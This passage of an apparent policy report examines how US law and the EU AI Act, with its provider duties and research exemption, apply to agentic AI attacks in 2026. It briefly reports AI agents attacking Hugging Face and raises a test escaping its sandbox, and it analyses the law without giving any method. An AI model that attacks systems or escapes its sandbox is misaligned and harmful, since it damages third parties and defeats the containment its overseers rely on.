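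None of the American bills settles how existing law applies to the attacks of 2026. In October, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) described lawmakers and experts as still debating whether to use the CFAA, FTC rules or new federal laws. According to MeriTalk, President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation.

The European Union's AI Act avoids the question of intention by giving companies duties that apply before anything goes wrong. It covers AI systems that operate "with varying levels of autonomy", a definition broad enough to include agents. Since August 2025, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

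The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased prototype, and it is an open question whether a test that escapes its sandbox still counts as research. The Act places its duties on the provider of each model. In the clinic's case, the providers behind Alder's, Birch's and Cedar's agents could each assess their own model carefully, but nobody would have a clear duty to assess the three together.
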